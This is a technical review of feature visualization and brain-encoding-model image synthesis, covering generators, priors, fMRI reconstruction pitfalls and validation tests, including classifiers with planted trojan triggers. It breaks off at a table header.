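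The winning images depended heavily on the starting picture. Of the labels an object detector assigned to them, 82% already applied to the starting picture. The newly added objects had almost no overlap between searches at the same site, and no more than between searches at different sites. This is good but incomplete evidence that stimulation did not simply make the monkey see the site's preferred image, since the same content should then have recurred. The lamps could not record activity, so nobody knew what the stimulated neurons preferred. The object detector would also have missed a shared colour or texture, and BigGAN is poor at drawing such features by themselves.

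Azadi, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Behavioral detectability of electrical stimulation of inferior temporal neurons* that monkeys detect electrical stimulation of inferior temporal (IT) neurons more easily while looking at those neurons' preferred images. According to Karami, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?*, far less is known about how stimulating IT neurons alters perception than about which objects they respond to. An image evolved with XDream gives evidence about what drives a neuron, but not about what the monkey would see if the neuron fired.

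## Synthesis guided by a predictive model of the brain

XDream gets a few thousand noisy responses from a neuron before the recording has to end. Researchers can instead show ordinary photographs during the recording, fit a model that predicts the response to any image, and run the search on the model. This encoding model is usually a vision network followed by a simple layer whose weights the researchers fit to the recorded responses. Since they know every weight, the search can use backpropagation again and evaluate as many images as it needs without noise. Ideally, the researchers then show the finished images to the same animal or person and record the responses, but many studies skip this step.

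It is hardly practical to generate images in response to a person's brain activity while recording it. Most human data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, expect that doing this during an fMRI scan would be difficult.

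### Errors from the generator and from the encoding model

Let r(x) be the real response to an image x and f(x) the encoding model's prediction. If the search succeeds, it returns x̂, the image in the generator's range with the highest predicted response. The real response to x̂ falls short of the highest possible response by

[max over all x of r(x) − max over the range of r(x)] + [max over the range of r(x) − r(x̂)]

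The first bracket is the loss from the generator, which may be unable to produce the best image. The second is the loss from the encoding model, which may rank the wrong image first. If the model's predictions are never off by more than e within the range, the second loss is at most 2e. In the worst case, the model underestimates the best image in the range by e and overestimates x̂ by e.

Researchers usually measure average accuracy on photographs, but e is the largest error on any image the generator can produce. The search also favours images whose responses the model overestimates, so a high predicted response is weak evidence of a high real one. Suppose 10,000 images all evoke a real response of 10, and the prediction errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 13.9, although the real response to that image is still 10.

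Predictive models of the brain make substantial errors even for photographs. In *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, Adeli, Minni and Kriegeskorte (2025) tested several encoding models on fMRI data from four people. One of their better models explained between 42% and 60% of the variance not due to noise, depending on the person.

Encoding models mostly learn from photographs, so their predictions are probably more reliable for images that resemble photographs. A generator that produces only such images may reduce the second error but increase the first.

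### Energy-guided diffusion for macaque V4

Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (2023), combined an ImageNet diffusion model with encoding models of 1,244 neurons in macaque V4. Their method, EGG, changes the noise estimate ε̂ at every denoising step:

ε̂ ← ε̂ + λ ∂E(x̂_0)/∂x_t

The energy E is to be minimized, so here it is minus the neuron's predicted response. As in EnergyDPS, the network under study receives the predicted clean image x̂_0. The alternative, training an encoding model on noisy images, would require showing noisy images to the monkeys. EGG rescales the gradient to length 1, so the guidance scale λ alone sets the strength of the guidance. This keeps the guidance from weakening where the response is nearly flat, but the samples no longer follow the tilted distribution. Sampling from that distribution requires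 guidance whose strength varies with the size of the gradient.

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used two encoding models. The "Gaussian" model takes its features from an adversarially robust ResNet-50 and reads them at a fixed position for each neuron. The "Attention" model learns its features from the V4 data and can change that position from image to image, as the receptive fields of V4 neurons sometimes shift. It predicted responses to new photographs 12% better than the Gaussian model, and was also better at predicting recorded responses to images that an earlier experiment had optimized with the Gaussian model.

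The study then optimized images for 90 neurons with EGG and with gradient ascent on pixels. The pixel method blurred the gradient to suppress noise. Both methods produced greyscale images with the same overall contrast and kept the best of three attempts. The study evaluated the results with a separately trained set of models, either of the same type as those used for optimization or of the other type.

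| Model used for the search | Model used for evaluation | Pixel ascent | EGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Gaussian | Attention | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention | Attention | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention | Gaussian | 4.42 | 5.50 |

The numbers are average predicted responses, and every difference between the methods except the first is statistically significant. EGG's images transferred better to the other type of encoding model, which suggests that the diffusion model kept the search away from some peculiarities of the encoding model that guided it. But changing the encoding model had a larger effect than changing the search method. The Attention model predicted a response of 10.56 to EGG images made with an Attention model and 6.53 to those made with a Gaussian model. At least one of the two models must be substantially wrong about some of these images.

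For a given neuron, both types of encoding model usually produced images of the same preferred feature, such as fur, an eye or a curve, but the Attention model's images were smaller on average.

A lower λ makes the images look more natural but lowers the predicted response. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used λ = 10 with the Gaussian model and λ = 5 with the Attention model for the comparison above, and tried values down to 1 to get more photograph-like images. EGG took 46 seconds per image, compared with 219 for pixel ascent. This matters if the images must be ready before the recording drifts or the electrodes lose the neuron.

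Better transfer between models is only indirect evidence about neurons. Both types of model learned from the same monkeys' responses to photographs, so they may agree more about photograph-like images even if the neurons don't respond as predicted. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues expect EGG's images to drive real neurons at least as well as those from pixel ascent, but they compared the methods using predicted responses.

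### BrainDiVE and human visual cortex

*Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (Luo, Wehbe and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar method, BrainDiVE, to whole regions of the human brain. The data come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI recordings of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. The encoding model converts an image into a CLIP embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the image's content. It then scales the embedding to unit norm and predicts each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the entries, with weights fitted separately for each person.

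BrainDiVE runs Stable Diffusion with an empty prompt and adds the gradient of the average predicted response across the chosen voxels. At each step, the encoding model receives a decoded mixture of the predicted clean image and the current noisy one:

x′_t = s · x̂_0 + (1 − s) · x_t, with s = √(1 − ᾱ_t)

Early in the process, s is close to 1, so the mixture is almost entirely the predicted clean image. Near the end, the current image is clean enough to use directly.

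Luo and colleagues first targeted voxels already known to prefer faces, places, bodies, words or food. To check the results, they used a CLIP model to sort the images into these five categories. For the first person, 77% of the top 100 generated images fell into the expected category, compared with 53% of the 100 photographs that had evoked the strongest measured responses. For the second, the figures were 79% and 64%. Part of this advantage may come from cleaner composition, since the photographs show everyday scenes that often contain several of the categories. The check also isn't very independent, because the encoding model and the classifier are both CLIP-type networks trained on the same collection of web images.

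The human ratings are more informative. Luo and colleagues compared two face-selective regions, the fusiform face area (FFA) and the occipital face area (OFA). They also divided the food-selective voxels and the occipital place area (OPA) into two clusters each, according to the encoding model's weights. Raters chose which of two groups of images had more of some property, or said they were the same. The table gives averages over the four people whose brain data Luo and colleagues used.

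| Which group has more | Photographs | BrainDiVE images |
|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic faces | FFA 41%, OFA 22% | FFA 70%, OFA 13% |
| Animals | FFA 25%, OFA 53% | FFA 18%, OFA 59% |
| Vegetables or fruit | Food 1 25%, Food 2 57% | Food 1 10%, Food 2 72% |
| Indoor scenes | OPA 1 80%, OPA 2 10% | OPA 1 89%, OPA 2 7% |

The photographs are the best evidence that these differences are real, because Luo and colleagues ranked the photographs by measured responses. BrainDiVE mostly exaggerates the same differences, which makes them easier to notice. This is useful for forming hypotheses, but BrainDiVE would also exaggerate an error in the encoding model. The exaggeration wasn't universal, since for two of the four people, raters saw a larger difference in animal content between the photographs than between the generated images.

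Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet tested whether the generated images maximize responses in the targeted regions. They call for new fMRI recordings with these images and with simpler ones designed to test the features the generated images seem to show.

### NeuroGen in the scanner

Gu and colleagues did run such a test, with images from an earlier method called NeuroGen, which uses BigGAN as its generator. NeuroGen first finds the ImageNet classes with the highest predicted response, then adjusts the noise vector within those classes. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues, 2021) describes a related method that optimizes the noise and the mixture of classes together.

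The encoding model averaged the predictions of eight models, one for each person in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Gu and colleagues used it to target part of the FFA, the extrastriate body area (EBA), and part of the visual word form area (VWFA), which responds to written words. For each region, they generated 40 images with the highest predicted response and 40 with a predicted response close to average, then selected 40 of each kind from 72,000 photographs. Six new people viewed all 480 images in the scanner.

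Images with a high predicted response evoked more activity in the targeted region than images with an average one, for generated images and photographs alike. The difference was larger where the encoding model was more accurate. This supports the encoding model, but beating average images is an easy test. The generated images did about as well as the best photographs in the FFA and EBA but significantly worse in the VWFA, probably because BigGAN can't produce readable text. Its images for the VWFA showed objects that normally carry text, such as speedometers, bottles and watches, but the text was illegible, while the photographs included readable road signs.

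In a second session, Gu and colleagues fitted an encoding model to each person's own responses and targeted the FFA again. In the targeted part of the FFA, the personalized images did not evoke significantly more activity than the group's images or those made for other people. They did evoke significantly more in some later face regions, which no search had targeted. In both sessions, generated images also evoked more activity than photographs in the most advanced of these regions, in the anterior temporal lobe. Gu and colleagues suggest that the images' novelty may demand more attention there. If so, the higher response wouldn't mean that the images match the region's preference better.

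NeuroGen also shows how hard it is to tell the two errors apart without further tests. Its images for the FFA often contained dogs. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (Khosla and Wehbe, 2026) attributes this to the many dog breeds in ImageNet. Both BigGAN and AlexNet, which supplies the encoding model's features, were trained on ImageNet, so either could have introduced the dogs. In a comparison by Luo and colleagues, BrainDiVE's FFA images contained more human faces and fewer animal faces than NeuroGen's, but the two methods differed in both the generator and the encoding model.

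### Searching without a generator

Without a generator, only the encoding model and a few hand-made restrictions shape the image. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo took this approach for macaque V4 in 2019. They fitted an encoding model to one layer of a vision network, optimized images by gradient ascent, and showed them to the monkeys. According to Gu and colleagues, the images controlled the firing of V4 sites as a group and, to some extent, independently. A member of the team told MIT News that the model was already useful whether or not people understood how it worked. That is a fair claim about control, but researchers can control a site with an image without knowing which of the image's features matter.

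Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, applied the approach to human fMRI. They predicted responses to two hours of film clips from about 78,000 features, drawn from 21 layers of an Inception network. Most of the responses came from earlier recordings. Before the search, they subtracted the average weights of the other voxels or regions from those of the target, so the images emphasize what distinguishes the target. Small random crops and rotations helped suppress noise.

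For single voxels in V2, an early visual area, the images showed high-contrast patches in the part of the visual field where the voxel was known to respond. Images for face-selective voxels contained eyes and mouths, and images for scene-selective voxels contained buildings, streets and receding ground. None of this content could have come from an image generator, although the Inception network had been trained on ImageNet photographs.

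Shinkle and Lescroart then optimized images for five whole regions and scanned people as they viewed them. In four of the five, a region's own images evoked a higher response than images made for the other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one person and in one, the FFA, for the other. When they optimized images with data from four people and showed them to four others, the difference was significant in three regions. The images therefore drive their target regions to some degree, even in new people. They were compared only with each other, so the results don't show whether they work better than photographs or images from a generator.

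Khosla and Wehbe trained the whole vision network on fMRI responses, without using ImageNet. For FFA voxels, their search produced face-like arrangements of large and small circles. EBA voxels gave elongated curves that loosely resemble limbs, and voxels in a scene-selective region gave window-like rectangles. The VWFA images are the most informative because they contained letter-like curves and strokes, whereas NeuroGen's generator had failed to draw legible letters. These images are much harder to interpret than those from a generator, and the evidence for them comes from the model rather than from new scans.

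The newest example also reports only predicted responses. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized still images for TRIBE v2, a large encoding model that predicts fMRI responses from the features of a video network. They restricted the search to coarse greyscale patterns and rewarded a high response in the target region relative to the rest of the cortex. From V1 to V4, the images progressed from small oriented edges to larger curves. For MT, a region that responds to motion, the images showed streaks like those in a photograph of a speeding car. The FFA images contained eyes, noses and mouths, though Bladon and Bent replaced one image in the published grid with the clearest face they had obtained. For a place-selective region, the search produced parallel lines, which they do not claim are scenes.

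The best FFA image had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. This comparison is rough because it uses only one photograph. Nobody had shown the image to a person, so the real FFA might respond to it less than to the photograph. Bladon and Bent suspect that such images partly exploit the model. When they allowed colour, the search reached almost the same response, 0.343, but covered the face with fine coloured texture.

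### Encoding models with equal scores

Evaluating the images with a second encoding model can detect some of these problems with little extra effort. *NeuroVolve* (2025) uses encoding models based on two vision-language networks, BLIP for the search and CLIP for validation. This can expose a peculiarity of one network, but not an error that both models learned from the same brain data.

Recording again while the animals view the synthesized images is a stronger test. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025) describes recordings from neurons in V3, V4 and anterior IT of five macaques. In the first session, the monkeys viewed about 1,000 photographs. Overnight, the experimenters fitted encoding models based on ten vision networks. For the most reliable recording channels, they then used each model to alter ten photographs to reach 11 levels of predicted response, from below the range that photographs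 evoke to above it. In the second session, the monkeys viewed these altered images.

Except for the one based on AlexNet, most of the models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. Yet their altered images differed substantially, so the models must have relied on different features. This can be hard to detect with photographs, because features that usually occur together predict a response equally well until they appear separately. For example, if a neuron responds to a round outline, a model could predict its response from the texture that round objects tend to have. Increasing that texture would raise the predicted response without affecting the neuron.

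The models performed differently in the second session. Images from adversarially trained networks consistently changed the neurons' responses in the intended direction, with a correlation above 0.8 for some of the best channels. These images emphasized shapes, while those from the other networks emphasized textures. The comparison is convincing because all the models were tested on the same neurons. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) also favours adversarially trained networks over standard ones as a basis for encoding models. Therefore, when a standard network guides the search, good predictions for photographs do not establish that the resulting images show what the neuron responds to.

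## How a learned prior adds or hides structure

A generator trained on photographs learns to put things in the same image if they usually appear together. The image it generates for a unit may therefore show two features when the unit responds to only one. The size of this effect is unknown for most units, but it has an exact formula if the unit is linear and the prior over images is Gaussian.

### A linear unit and a Gaussian prior

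Let the activation be a weighted sum of the pixel values,

a(x) = w·x

where w holds one weight for each pixel. The gradient ∂a(x)/∂x is then w for every image, so gradient ascent on pixels, starting from a blank image, simply draws w.

Now let natural images follow a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, a table that records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. The tilted distribution, which reweights natural images by exp(β a(x)), is proportional to

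exp(−½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x + β w·x)

Completing the square gives the exponent

−½ (x − βΣw)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − βΣw) + a constant

This is a Gaussian with the same covariance as before, but its mean has moved from zero to βΣw, so the average picture shows Σw rather than w.

Searching through a generator gives the same result. If a linear generator G(z) = Az receives codes from a standard Gaussian, its images have covariance Σ = AAᵀ. The gradient of the activation with respect to the code is Aᵀw, so gradient ascent from z = 0 moves the code along Aᵀw. The generator turns this into an image along AAᵀw = Σw.

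### Two correlated pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The first pixel stands for a lawn mower and the second for grass. A unit with w = (1, 0) responds to the mower and ignores the grass. Since Σw = (1, 0.8), the average picture with β = 2 is (2, 1.6). If the pixels were uncorrelated under the prior, it would be (2, 0).

The activation is 2 in both cases because the second pixel has zero weight. Measuring the activation of the finished picture therefore can't show that the grass came from the prior. The grass is added structure, meaning content the generator produces that doesn't affect the unit's activation.

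The search can add grass even when the generator can produce a mower without it. A generator with x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ has the right covariance, and it can produce (2, 0), a mower without grass, from the code (2, −2.67). But the gradient for z₂ is zero, so the search changes only z₁, which adds grass along with the mower. Penalizing long codes, as DGN-AM does, wouldn't help, because the picture with grass has a shorter code, (2, 0).

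Drawing many samples is of limited help. In the tilted distribution, the grass pixel has mean 1.6 and standard deviation 1, so it is positive in about 95% of samples. An investigator who saw grass in 19 out of 20 pictures might mistake it for an essential feature.

The picture can even show an effect in the wrong direction. The table below holds the weight on the mower at 1 and the correlation at 0.8, and sets β so that the mower pixel averages 2.

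| Weight on grass | Average picture | Activation | Activation with grass set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2, 1.86) | 2.93 | 2 |
| 0 | (2, 1.6) | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 2 |
| −0.8 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | (2, −2) | 4 | 2 |

In the first row, the grass is required structure because removing it lowers the response. With a weight of −0.5, grass suppresses the unit, but the picture still shows grass. With a weight of −0.8, the effects of the unit and the prior cancel, and the picture is the same as for a unit that ignores grass under an uncorrelated prior. This picture has no grass to remove, so to detect the suppression one would have to add some and see the activation fall.

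### What the unit fixes and what the prior fills in

Photographs aren't Gaussian and most units aren't linear, but part of the result needs neither assumption, because tilting never changes the relative probabilities of equally activating images. If the activation depends on an image only through some property u, such as the shape of a mower, the tilted distribution q factors into

q(x) = q(u) · p(x | u)

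The unit changes only how often each value of u occurs, and the prior determines the rest of the image given u. In the two-pixel example, u is the mower pixel, and the grass pixel has mean 0.8u and standard deviation 0.6 for every β.

For a gradient search through a nonlinear generator, a similar formula holds one step at a time. A small step changes the image by approximately

η J Jᵀ ∂a(x)/∂x

where J is again the matrix of derivatives ∂G(z)/∂z. The product JJᵀ plays the part of Σ, though it differs from image to image, and it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the generator's metric JᵀJ. In the two-pixel example the eigenvalues of Σ are 1.8 and 0.2, a ratio of only nine, so the far more uneven generators that Wang and Ponce measured can distort the pixel gradient much more.

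The formula also applies to comparisons between units. If two linear units share a prior and a value of β, their average pictures differ by βΣ(w₁ − w₂). A difference between the pictures means that the units differ, but the prior also spreads the difference in their weights to correlated pixels. With β = 2, a unit with weights (1, 0) gives (2, 1.6) and a unit with weights (0.5, 0) gives (1, 0.8). The second picture has half as much grass, although neither unit responds to grass.

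Leaving out the generator does not fully solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that a hand-made penalty R(x) acts as an implicit prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)), so the image reflects the penalty as well as what activates the unit. For example, if a unit responds only to the first of two pixels, and the penalty is the sum of their squared values plus four times their squared difference, the best image is proportional to (5, 4), where the second pixel is nonzero only because of the penalty. A smoothness penalty spreads the weights only to neighbouring pixels, which people recognize as blur, whereas a learned prior can add a whole well-drawn lawn that does not look like an artifact.

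### Structure the generator leaves out

The opposite error is omitted structure, which is content that the unit responds to but the generator cannot produce or rarely produces. For example, a generator with a single code entry might always give both pixels the same value. A unit with w = (1, −1) responds to the difference between the pixels, so its activation is zero for every image this generator can produce. The gradient Aᵀw is also zero, so the search never moves.

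That failure is easy to notice. The failure for a unit with w = (1, −0.5) is harder to notice, because the gradient is nonzero and the search still produces pictures, such as (2, 2) with an activation of 1. The generator can't draw (2, 0), which would give 2, or (2, −2), which would give 3. Similarly, if a generator draws churches without fences, the search for a fence detector would still produce pictures, but none would show the fences that activate it more strongly.

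A learned prior can also hide content because that content is rare. With a correlation of 0.8 and β = 2, a unit with w = (1, 1) reaches an average activation of 7.2, while one with w = (1, −1) reaches only 0.8, because the prior makes mismatched pixels improbable. Using the same guidance strength for every unit therefore produces the weakest activations in units that respond to the rarest content.

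Activation is more useful for detecting structure the prior omits than structure it adds. If a photograph or the result of a pixel search activates the unit much more than the generator's best image, then either the generator cannot produce something that matters to the unit, or the search through the generator's images failed to find it. However, the pixel search often achieves its higher activation with static. Static still counts as omitted structure because the unit responds to it, but its omission is a serious loss only for some purposes, such as studying why networks misread altered images, and not for finding out which photographs excite a unit.

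Because a natural-image prior favours plausible pictures, Zhou and colleagues describe EnergyDPS as only an approximation to an explanation that people can understand. They still defend natural images as the reference, because people can inspect them directly and the network under study is a model of natural images. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing a prior, but they don't help determine whether a lawn in a generated image reflects what the unit responds to or was added by the prior.

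### Filters and patterns

Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one pixel and the unit's activation across natural images. Σw is therefore more than a corrupted version of w, because it shows what tends to be present when the unit is active.

Brain-imaging researchers have a well-developed account of this distinction. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) consider decoders that estimate a brain signal as a weighted sum of many recording channels. They call the weights a filter and the signal's strength in each channel a pattern. In their simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a heartbeat and the other records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), which subtracts the heartbeat, so the second channel gets as much weight as the first although it contains none of the signal.

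Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern belonging to a filter w is proportional to Σw, where Σ is now the covariance of the recordings. In a second example, the best filter for telling two conditions apart is proportional to (1, 2) and the pattern to (1, 0). The second channel has twice the weight of the first, but its average is the same in both conditions and it only cancels noise. They also simulate 64 channels with a known pattern. The filters of three classifiers correlate with that pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, while the patterns computed from those filters correlate with it at 0.96 or more. They therefore warn that a surgeon who used filter weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

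This is the best argument for a learned prior, because the prior turns a hard-to-read filter into a pattern. For example, the unit with weights (1, −0.8) computes x₁ − 0.8x₂, the part of the mower pixel that the grass doesn't predict, so its activation is uncorrelated with grass across natural images. The picture (2, 0) shows this correctly. Someone who saw only the weights might think the unit detects missing grass.

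The surgeon uses the decoder only as a tool for learning about the brain, but in activation maximization the unit itself is the object of study. Haufe and colleagues note that when experimenters control brain activity, for instance with light, and measure its effect on behaviour, the model to interpret becomes the one that predicts behaviour from brain activity. Activation maximization is a case of this kind, because the investigator controls the image and measures the activation. The weights w predict what happens if someone removes the grass from a photograph, while the pattern Σw only predicts how active the unit tends to be on photographs that contain grass.

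Haufe and colleagues add that a pattern also highlights processes that only accompany the one under study. Data analysis can't separate correlations that come from the brain's organization from those that come from the choice of stimuli. The same difficulty arises when an image shows grass beside a mower.

The defence of Σw also assumes that the generator has learned the right covariance. If grass appears beside mowers more reliably in the generator's images than in real photographs, so that the correlation is 0.95 instead of 0.8, the picture becomes (2, 1.9). The picture then shows what accompanies the unit's activity in the generator's images, and overstates how often grass accompanies it in real ones.

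### How much the synthesized grass proves

We can use the two-pixel model to calculate how much the grass in Nguyen and colleagues' synthetic lawn mower image should have raised their confidence that the unit uses grass as context.

Suppose that the weight on grass is either 0 or 0.5, that both are equally likely beforehand, and that β again keeps the mower pixel at an average of 2. Under the correlated prior, a sample from the tilted distribution shows grass, meaning a positive second pixel, 96.8% of the time if the unit responds to grass and 94.5% if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing grass in one sample raises the probability that the unit responds to grass from 50% to 50.6%. Under an uncorrelated prior, the two figures would be 84% and 50%, and the probability would rise to 63%.

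The grass does justify more confidence, as Nguyen and colleagues claimed, but the gain is tiny when the generator usually produces grass with mowers, because an observation can't favour one hypothesis much if it is nearly certain under both. This reason holds whatever weights are assumed, although they affect the exact numbers.

A sample without grass would be more informative, lowering the probability from 50% to 37%. More generally, the parts of a picture that differ from what the generator usually draws reveal the most about a unit. This is why the houses among the faces in PPGN's pictures for unit 196 were useful.

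### Spurious reconstruction from brain activity

Researchers who reconstruct what a person saw from fMRI recordings face the same problem, but they can compare the result with the true image. Their methods have two parts. A translator, usually a linear regression, predicts an image's features from the brain activity, and a generator turns those features into a picture. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa and colleagues, 2025) tested the parts separately for two methods that use text-guided diffusion models. Both methods had produced striking results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, but did much worse on a second dataset, Deeprecon, whose test images came from categories absent from the training images.

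In a test of the generator, the text-guided methods received the true features of the target image, as if the translator had made no errors. They still produced pictures that matched the target in meaning but not in appearance. An older method, which reconstructs images from the intermediate layers of a vision network, came close to the original. Even with perfect decoding, much of the visible detail in the text-guided methods' pictures would come from the generator rather than the target image.

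One test compared the translator's predicted features with the true features of the test image and of all 8,859 training images. The predicted CLIP features were closest to those of the right image in nearly 0% of cases. The dataset's images fell into about 40 clusters, most of which a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe. Trained without one of these clusters, the translator often assigned none of that cluster's test images to the right cluster. A control trained on equally many images, with no cluster missing, did much better, so the translator had evidently learned to choose among familiar categories.

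The algebra of regression helps explain this. For a linear translator that uses the same voxels for every feature, the predicted features are always a weighted sum of the training features:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

Here yᵢ holds the features of the i-th training image, and the brain activity determines only the weights mᵢ. Like a generator, the translator has a limited range, which is narrow if the training images form only a few clusters. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, adding clusters helped, and the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* analyses sparse regression as another possible remedy when training data are scarce.

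One of the two methods also generated five pictures for each test image and kept the one most similar to the image the person had seen. When Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure with shuffled brain activity, it still produced convincing pictures. The shuffled data no longer held usable information about the image, so the resemblance had to come from the limited variety of outputs and from the selection.

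A common score hides such failures. It measures how often a prediction is closer to the true image than to another test image. If the test images fall into k equally large categories, and the method always gets the category right but guesses within it, the expected score is

0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)

This is 75% for two categories and almost 99% for 40. Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the text-guided reconstructions are largely a mixture of classification and hallucination. They tested two methods on one person from each dataset, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The category may well still be real content decoded from the brain, while the generator supplies the particular giraffe.

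Realism used to be persuasive because unfaithful reconstructions rarely looked realistic. Suppose that one reconstruction in ten is faithful and that faithful ones always look realistic. If only 12 in 100 reconstructions look realistic, 10 of those 12 are faithful, so realism is good evidence. If a diffusion model makes all 100 look realistic, only 10 of the 100 are faithful, so realism no longer helps identify them. The same calculation applies to pictures of units, where there is no true image to check against.

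In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how little brain data a reconstruction needs. They used a linear map to compress about 14,000 voxels to a few numbers, trained the rest of the method on those numbers, and compared the results with those of the original method. For BrainDiffuser, a text-guided method that Shirakawa and colleagues also tested, 50 numbers were enough to reach 95% of the original score on CLIP similarity, 89% on pixel correlation and 75% on DreamSim, a measure of perceptual similarity. About 16 dimensions accounted for at least 95% of the variance in those 50 numbers.

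These percentages overstate the contribution of the 50 numbers, because the generator scores well without any brain data. Mayo and colleagues showed this by training the method on random noise instead of the recordings. They propose that every reconstruction study report this baseline, along with a ceiling computed from the true image features. The ceilings were surprisingly low for the two image methods they tested, consistent with Shirakawa and colleagues' finding that the generator alters the picture even when given the right features.

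## Tests with known training data, edits and real images

A picture of a unit has no true image to compare it with, unlike a reconstruction from brain activity. The features that Zhou and colleagues visualized also have no true labels. Investigators can avoid this problem by training a network whose units must respond to something they have chosen.

### Classifiers trained on altered photographs

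In the DGN-AM paper, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their images show what activates the units or what the prior tends to generate. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes, half containing ordinary ImageNet photographs and half containing altered ones. To make the altered photographs, they cut each image into quarters and rearranged the quarters randomly for the first network, changed the order of the colour channels from red-green-blue to blue-red-green for the second, and applied a Gaussian blur of radius 3 for the third.

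They then visualized both halves of each network with the same fc6 generator. Units trained on ordinary photographs often gave coherent, sharp objects in realistic colours. Units trained on altered photographs gave cut-up objects, unnatural colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. The generator can't have caused this difference, and it evidently doesn't make every image look natural.

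This test was easy to pass, though. If the altered classes repeat the ordinary ones, as the description suggests, only the alteration separates an altered brambling from an ordinary one, so training forces the unit to rely on it. The unit is then like the one with a weight of −1 on grass in the two-pixel model, whose picture had no grass despite the correlated prior. The picture is harder to trust when a unit ignores a detail altogether, and none of the three alterations was designed to create such a unit. Cutting up a photograph of a lawn mower leaves the grass in it, so a unit that ignores grass could still get a picture of a scrambled mower with scrambled grass. The experiment therefore shows that the generator can depart from natural images when the unit's gradient pushes it that way, but not that the unit requires everything in the picture.

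The generator also inverts features of CaffeNet, whose architecture all three networks share, so the result may not hold for other architectures. Nguyen and colleagues judged the pictures by eye. They could have used a separate classifier, trained to distinguish altered photographs from ordinary ones, to count how many pictures showed the alteration.

A harder version of this test would change only the backgrounds of the training images. One classifier would be trained on mowers photographed on lawns and another on the same mowers pasted onto random backgrounds, and both would be visualized with the same generator. If the second classifier's visualizations still showed lawns, the lawns would probably come from the generator.

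### Splitting classes by viewpoint

Many DGN-AM pictures don't show the whole object in a standard pose (a canonical view). For dog classes, they often show patches of fur instead of a dog on four legs. The generator may be unable to draw a whole dog, or the unit may not respond more strongly to a whole dog than to fur.

Nguyen and colleagues took five classes with such pictures and moved all the canonical photographs in each one into a new class. They added modified copies of the photographs (data augmentation) to bring each of the ten resulting classes up to about 1,300 images, then trained a network on all 1,005 classes. The units for the new classes produced pictures of an entire school bus with wheels and windows, a standing Irish terrier and a standing tabby cat seen from the front. The units for the classes with the remaining photographs produced pictures much like the earlier ones.

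The generator can therefore draw a whole bus, and the search can find it. Nguyen and colleagues think the earlier pictures lacked one because few of the training photographs were canonical.

| Pictures not canonical | Canonical photographs | Pictures often canonical | Canonical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
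| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

Most of these figures fit the explanation, but the cup and the joystick are only one point apart and fall on opposite sides. Two per cent of 1,300 photographs is 26, so nearly all the training images for the new school bus class were copies of a few originals, and the unit may have learned something peculiar to them.

### Planted triggers

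Researchers can also plant individual false associations, known as trojans, in a network. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 in an ImageNet ResNet-50. Four were triggered by a natural object. For example, they relabelled training photographs containing a fork as "cicada". Another four were triggered by a small patch pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley emoji, and the last four by a style applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain. If the synthetic pictures for "cicada" contain no fork, they omit a feature known to affect that output.

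Casper and colleagues tested nine ways of synthesizing images. Two of them used a trained image generator to make patches that push a photograph towards the false label, one by changing the generator's internal activations and the other by fine-tuning its weights. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and picked each trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With every method, people picked the right trigger less than half the time overall, and no method revealed the style triggers. The two generator methods were among the best, but so was a search that generates the image with a small network not trained on photographs.

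*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, by Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), reports a follow-up on the same planted triggers. One entry fine-tuned BigGAN and beat the previous record of 49%. Entrants also had to guess four secret triggers, each an object that made the network more likely to give a photograph a particular label: a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag".

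| Entry | What it works with | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
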